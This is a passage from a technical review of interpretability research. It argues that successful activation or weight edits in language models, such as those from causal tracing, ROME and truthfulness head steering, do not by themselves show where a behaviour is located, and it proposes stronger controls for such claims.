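Weight patching and activation patching selected different components. For the instruction to write in capitals, patching activations between the models pointed to attention heads in the middle layers and to nearby neurons, while patching weights pointed much more to MLP neurons in early layers.

Sun and colleagues found that disabling a few of the heads chosen by activation patching badly damaged the tuned model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it in the base model. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more. The researchers conclude that early neurons supply a signal about the instruction, middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text.

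As further evidence, they traced which neurons feed the top 20 heads. On average, these neurons overlapped with those from weight patching by 34 to 37 per cent, depending on the model. However, the two methods are not fully independent. Both scores multiply weight changes by gradients of the same similarity measure, so a neuron that scores highly on one will tend to score highly on the other.

The comparison is also biased against attention heads. Sun and colleagues replaced all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices, because several heads in some models share the same key and value matrices. If training changed what a head reads through its value matrix, this test would miss most of the change. The low scores for heads are therefore weak evidence against the value-output view.

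The results for neurons are more informative, and they fit poorly with all three structural priors, since none of them singles out the MLP. Across layers, MLP weights also changed more on average in training than attention weights, though the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Within each neuron, the weights that determine when it is active mattered more than the weights that determine what it writes. Ranking neurons by their gate and up-projection weights gave the best restoration, while the down-projection alone identified the important neurons much less well. To first order, gate and up-projection updates are the changes that a shift in the MLP's input can imitate, so this result is somewhat encouraging for edits to the hidden state.

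Different instructions used rather different neurons. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually produced the strongest recovery on that same instruction. There was some transfer between instructions, but no sign of one set of neurons for following instructions in general.

On the tasks in the study, the important heads attended substantially more to the instruction tokens in the tuned model than in the base model. This contradicts the stricter version of the value-output view, in which attention weights keep their old values after tuning. The looser version requires only that the QK matrices stay the same, and testing it would take a weight patch that moves the QK and OV matrices separately.

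## Whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour lives

Patching activations and patching weights picked out different components of the same Llama models, and both had some success. This is a problem for an argument that function vectors, ReFT and the value-output view all rely on to some degree. The argument is that if an edit confined to one part of the model produces a behaviour, the behaviour is located there. It also assumes that the same edit would have failed elsewhere, or at least worked less well.

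*Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into small weight changes to individual attention heads and MLP neurons. The changes that made a model more truthful fell mostly on a few heads, and the paper describes control of truthfulness as "predominantly mediated by attention heads". But the pattern only shows where this procedure places its edits, and another procedure might place equally good edits elsewhere.

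*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a control handle from a mechanism. A steering vector that reliably makes a model more polite is a handle. Calling it the model's representation of politeness also requires evidence that the model uses that direction in its ordinary computation. The researchers examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

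### Tracing facts and editing them

Hase and colleagues tested the argument on factual knowledge. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to help choose which layers to edit. They added random noise to the tokens naming a fact's subject, which in one example cut the model's probability of answering "Seattle" for the Space Needle's location from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers from a run without noise and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Layers that restored much of it supposedly held the fact.

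Hase and colleagues used ROME, which overwrites one fact with a rank-one change to the down-projection of a single MLP layer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to overwrite at the layers where its tracing effect is large.

The tracing effect barely predicted edit success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8.

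These figures are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success, a second dataset, a second model and three other editing methods. Across all the methods and goals compared, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

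Hase and colleagues also changed the goal of the edit. Tracing was no better a guide to erasing a fact than to writing a new one over it, although one would expect the fact's location to matter more for erasure. The link between tracing and edit success was strongest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to the noised prompt, the goal that most resembles tracing itself. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points.

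They suggest that a fact builds up gradually over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, which is a separate question from where to intervene. The experiments cover short factual prompts, models of up to 6 billion parameters and edits to MLPs, so they don't directly test claims about attention heads or subspaces.

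Causal tracing may simply find the wrong place, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Tracing is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows where a fact really is. Using another attribution method as the answer key would be circular, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, since it would measure only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* instead trains knowledge into parameters chosen in advance. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) also uses a known location in an experiment on making a model forget. Researchers could identify the location accurately, but this did not predict where it was better to intervene.

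*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of unlearning and knowledge editing often report a large advantage for located parameters over random ones, and suggests that this is because they mostly deal with facts, which depend on MLPs. For skills that depend on attention, it reports that further training changes the circuits so much that a map made beforehand soon becomes outdated. If this is right, the two views that single out attention have weaker support than the literature on editing facts suggests.

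### The best edit at a random head

Wang and Veitch examined attention heads in the same way. They started from Inference-Time Intervention, which picks heads whose truthfulness probes are accurate and shifts their outputs by a computed amount. In Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, they edited the 16 of 1,024 heads with the most accurate probes.

They first compared these heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The score was again the rate of truthful answers multiplied by the rate of informative ones. The chosen heads did far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and many random sets had no noticeable effect, so this random control alone would have made the result look very convincing.

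However, the computed shift comes from the same activations as the probe. A head with a poor probe also gets a noisy shift, so it may fail because the edit is bad rather than because the head is the wrong place. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit that each set of heads allows. They trained on pairs of a truthful answer $y^+$ and an untruthful one $y^-$, minimising

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

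where $\pi$ is the edited model's probability and $\pi_0$ the original's. The loss is similar to the DPO loss used for LoFiT, but it aims for a fixed gap of $1/2\tau$ between the two terms and stops pushing once the model reaches it. The edit in each layer is

$$h \;\to\; h + (a^\top z) \sum_{i \in S} W_O^i\, b_i$$

Here $z$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, $S$ is the set of heads chosen for editing, and $a$ and $b$ are trained. The vector $b_i$ works like an offset on head $i$, and $a^\top z$ sets the strength of that offset for each token.

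With trained edits, the chosen heads largely lost their advantage. Edits to them did about as well as an edit with access to every head, but so did edits to many of the random sets that had performed so badly before.

Editing sixteen heads might give training enough freedom to produce any behaviour, so they also tested single heads. Five of 24 random heads worked as well as editing every head, though none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, so no single one of them can be where truthfulness is located.

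The "full model" in the comparison is a rank-1 LoRA on the attention output matrices, which is much weaker than full fine-tuning, so the claim that one head can match fine-tuning the whole model is too strong. This does not affect the comparison between chosen and random heads. More importantly, Wang and Veitch describe restricting only $b$ to the chosen heads, which leaves $a$ able to read every head in the layer. An edit to one random head can therefore take its signal from the other 31. The experiment shows that many heads are good places to write an edit, but it is weaker evidence of how many carry useful information.

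Editing any of the other 19 heads alone did not match the full edit, so the heads are not interchangeable. Heads with accurate probes also did slightly better on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. LoFiT's selected heads also beat random ones on TruthfulQA under multiple-choice scoring, so the two studies conflict less than they first seem to. Wang and Veitch studied only one behaviour in one model, but one clear case is enough to show that we cannot safely infer where a behaviour is located from a successful edit.

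### A behaviour that returns by another route

The result of removing something from a model may hold only for the model's current weights, although removal looks like a better test than addition. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering edits into the weights of five chat models and then trained all the weights further on ordinary data. One of the edits suppressed an existing behaviour by weakening or removing a single direction in the outputs of the models' components.

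The edit worked well at first, so the direction seemed necessary for the behaviour. Further supervised training then undid an average of 69 per cent of the effect on behaviour, although only about 0.1 per cent of the training examples opposed the edit. This training reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the weight change in any run. A second kind of training, with different data and a sparser signal against the edit, undid only 2 per cent of the effect on behaviour.

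Training had apparently given the models another way to produce the behaviour. Glass and colleagues did not trace this new route or check whether steering along the old direction would still work. The new route may even involve the old direction. Training changed the weights along that direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the one the edit had removed. Either way, a little more training can make a necessary component unnecessary.

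### An edit that does locate something

Some of the evidence is positive. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to read a list of moves and write the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then edited the hidden state at the token that records this bit to encode the opposite value, leaving the visible text unchanged.

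In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited value in 80 and 91 per cent of cases. Editing a random subspace of the same rank produced this result about 2 per cent of the time. Changing the next move changed the model's answer to match. An edit that merely made one answer more likely could not do this, so later layers must have been using the edited value, which the researchers call a register, as the task requires.

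One direction in the register was enough for the full effect in the first version of the task, and two were enough in the second. But the route from the register to the next state was more spread out in the second version. In the first, cutting one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the effect. In the second, no single component accounted for more than 24 per cent, and a route of four connections accounted for about 69 per cent. A behaviour can thus depend on one or two directions at one token while the computation that uses them is spread over several components. ReFT's assumption could therefore be right about where a value is stored but be of little help in locating that computation.

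This is good evidence of location, but the task was unusually favourable. The researchers had trained the model to write its state at a known token, and they knew exactly what each edit should change next. For a behaviour like politeness, there is no rule for what an edit should change.

### Replies, and the methods they help

Supporters of function vectors can answer that Wang and Veitch tested optimised edits, and that a random head can succeed only because the edit is trained. The function vector method selects heads without training, by testing the indirect effect of each head's own average output. A head whose output contains no information about the task should rarely pass this test. This is a good defence of how the method chooses heads, but it does not help LoFiT, JoLA or ReFT, which all train their edits. It helps the value-output view only where the experiment starts from the model's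 own activations.

The reply is weaker for the vector that the method then inserts. Shih and colleagues tested one task in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. On prompts with shuffled examples, replacing the final token's hidden state at one layer with the one from the correct prompt had almost no effect. Inserting a function vector at the same layer produced 54 and 82 per cent of the effect of replacing the hidden state at that layer and every later layer. But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two hidden states, and when the researchers shrank them to that length, the vectors had almost no effect.

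Some of the mismatch comes from the set-up, because Shih and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 15 and 10, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs at normal strength. The natural difference may also be small because the relevant heads write mostly in later layers. Still, the vector does not recreate the state the model would normally reach at that layer. In the Qwen model, three other directions of the same length worked slightly better than the function vector, though a random direction did worse. The heads may carry the model's own task signal, but the edit delivers it unnaturally.

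Necessity tests provide a second reply, and they again support function vectors most. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads does far more harm than removing random ones, whether they replaced the outputs with an average, with zero or with another head's output. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for weighing evidence. Removing eight heads selected on symbolic yes-or-no prompts lowered accuracy on natural-language questions by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

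Cheng and colleagues froze the values during refusal steering, which partly tested whether value-output writes are necessary, but only for steering, not for fine-tuning. Neither LoFiT nor ReFT has a removal test. The dispute over subspace illusions suggests that ReFT's trained edits can create a route that the model did not have.

Even a head that passes several tests may not do what its name implies. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for heads that carry a requested computation, such as adding two clock times. In a Qwen model, removing five heads damaged answers to time questions much more than answers to other questions. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Quirke then moved the heads' activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability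 of the addition answer by 1.21, but activations from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The heads evidently carried something about the context rather than an instruction to add.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about eight of 15 model-task combinations and found clean transfer in none. The same procedure recovered known function vectors in prompts that left the task open. So function vector heads have passed a test that many necessary heads fail, at least when the prompt contains no competing instruction.

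A third reply is that a prior can be useful without being true. This works well for ReFT and LoFiT as training methods, since they are judged on task scores and efficiency. The choice of site can matter for training even if the behaviour was never located there. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) trained adapters in different parts of Llama 3.1 8B and found that most differences between sites remained when the adapters had similar capacity. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tried to install simple associations, such as saying B after A, in spare components at twelve depths. These components did not hold the associations beforehand, so a successful edit there is not evidence that they did. The edits were harder in attention, where they succeeded once the researchers also changed the queries and keys. This counts somewhat against the value-output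 view for behaviours that need a new trigger.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test matters only if it carries over to other inputs, which depends on what the edit has changed. This is their reply to the pragmatic view that an edit only needs to be useful. They cite steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar text and fact edits that fail when someone rephrases the question. Someone who only wants an easy way to imitate a chatbot's style can check the outputs and ignore the mechanism, but that isn't enough for someone who wants to monitor honesty by watching a few heads, because the behaviour might change through the other heads.

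### Controls for a claim about location

The first is the matched random control, with the same number of heads and trained parameters, the same amount of tuning, and enough random draws to show how much the results vary. Some of the random sites should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, to separate the effect of the head from that of the layer. The edit should also be the best available at each site. Wang and Veitch's first comparison used random heads and produced a tiny $p$-value, but it would have been misleading without their second comparison.

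Researchers should also remove the supposed source of the behaviour, since inserting a new behaviour may leave the old one in place. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that after an edit to a fact in Llama 3 8B, some later attention heads still brought the original fact to the last token. Switching those heads off made the old answer less likely and the new one more likely. Researchers should then check that the removal worked. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), deleting the one direction that a probe uses does not delete the information, because a new probe can often find it again. Training a second probe after the deletion tests for this and takes little compute. Given the results of Glass and colleagues, the removal test may also be worth repeating after further training.

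Researchers need to test an edit on unrelated tasks too, because some components matter for almost every task. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studied how a cue in the prompt affects a model's explanation of its own answer. The 24 highest-scoring components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as matched random ones. But another control did not show that these components carried any information about which cue it was, and the paper attributes the result to their general importance. Recovering more of an effect than random components do is therefore not enough to show that a behaviour is located in particular components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how much accuracy a model loses on a circuit's own task and on other tasks when researchers remove the circuit. Its average necessity score was 0.56 to 0.59 for circuits found by one method and 0.11 to 0.14 for those found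 by another, so a claim that a circuit is necessary also depends on how researchers found the circuit.

A study should report what the model writes as well as its logits. In the small experiment with bad medical advice, adding one direction eliminated the clean model's preference for safe answers on a multiple-choice score but left most of its written answers safe. Wang and Veitch found that the chosen heads had a small advantage on multiple-choice scores and none in generated answers. Quirke counts a transfer as successful only if it changes which answer ranks first. Logits are still useful for detecting effects too small to change an answer, but a claim about behaviour needs evidence that the answers change.
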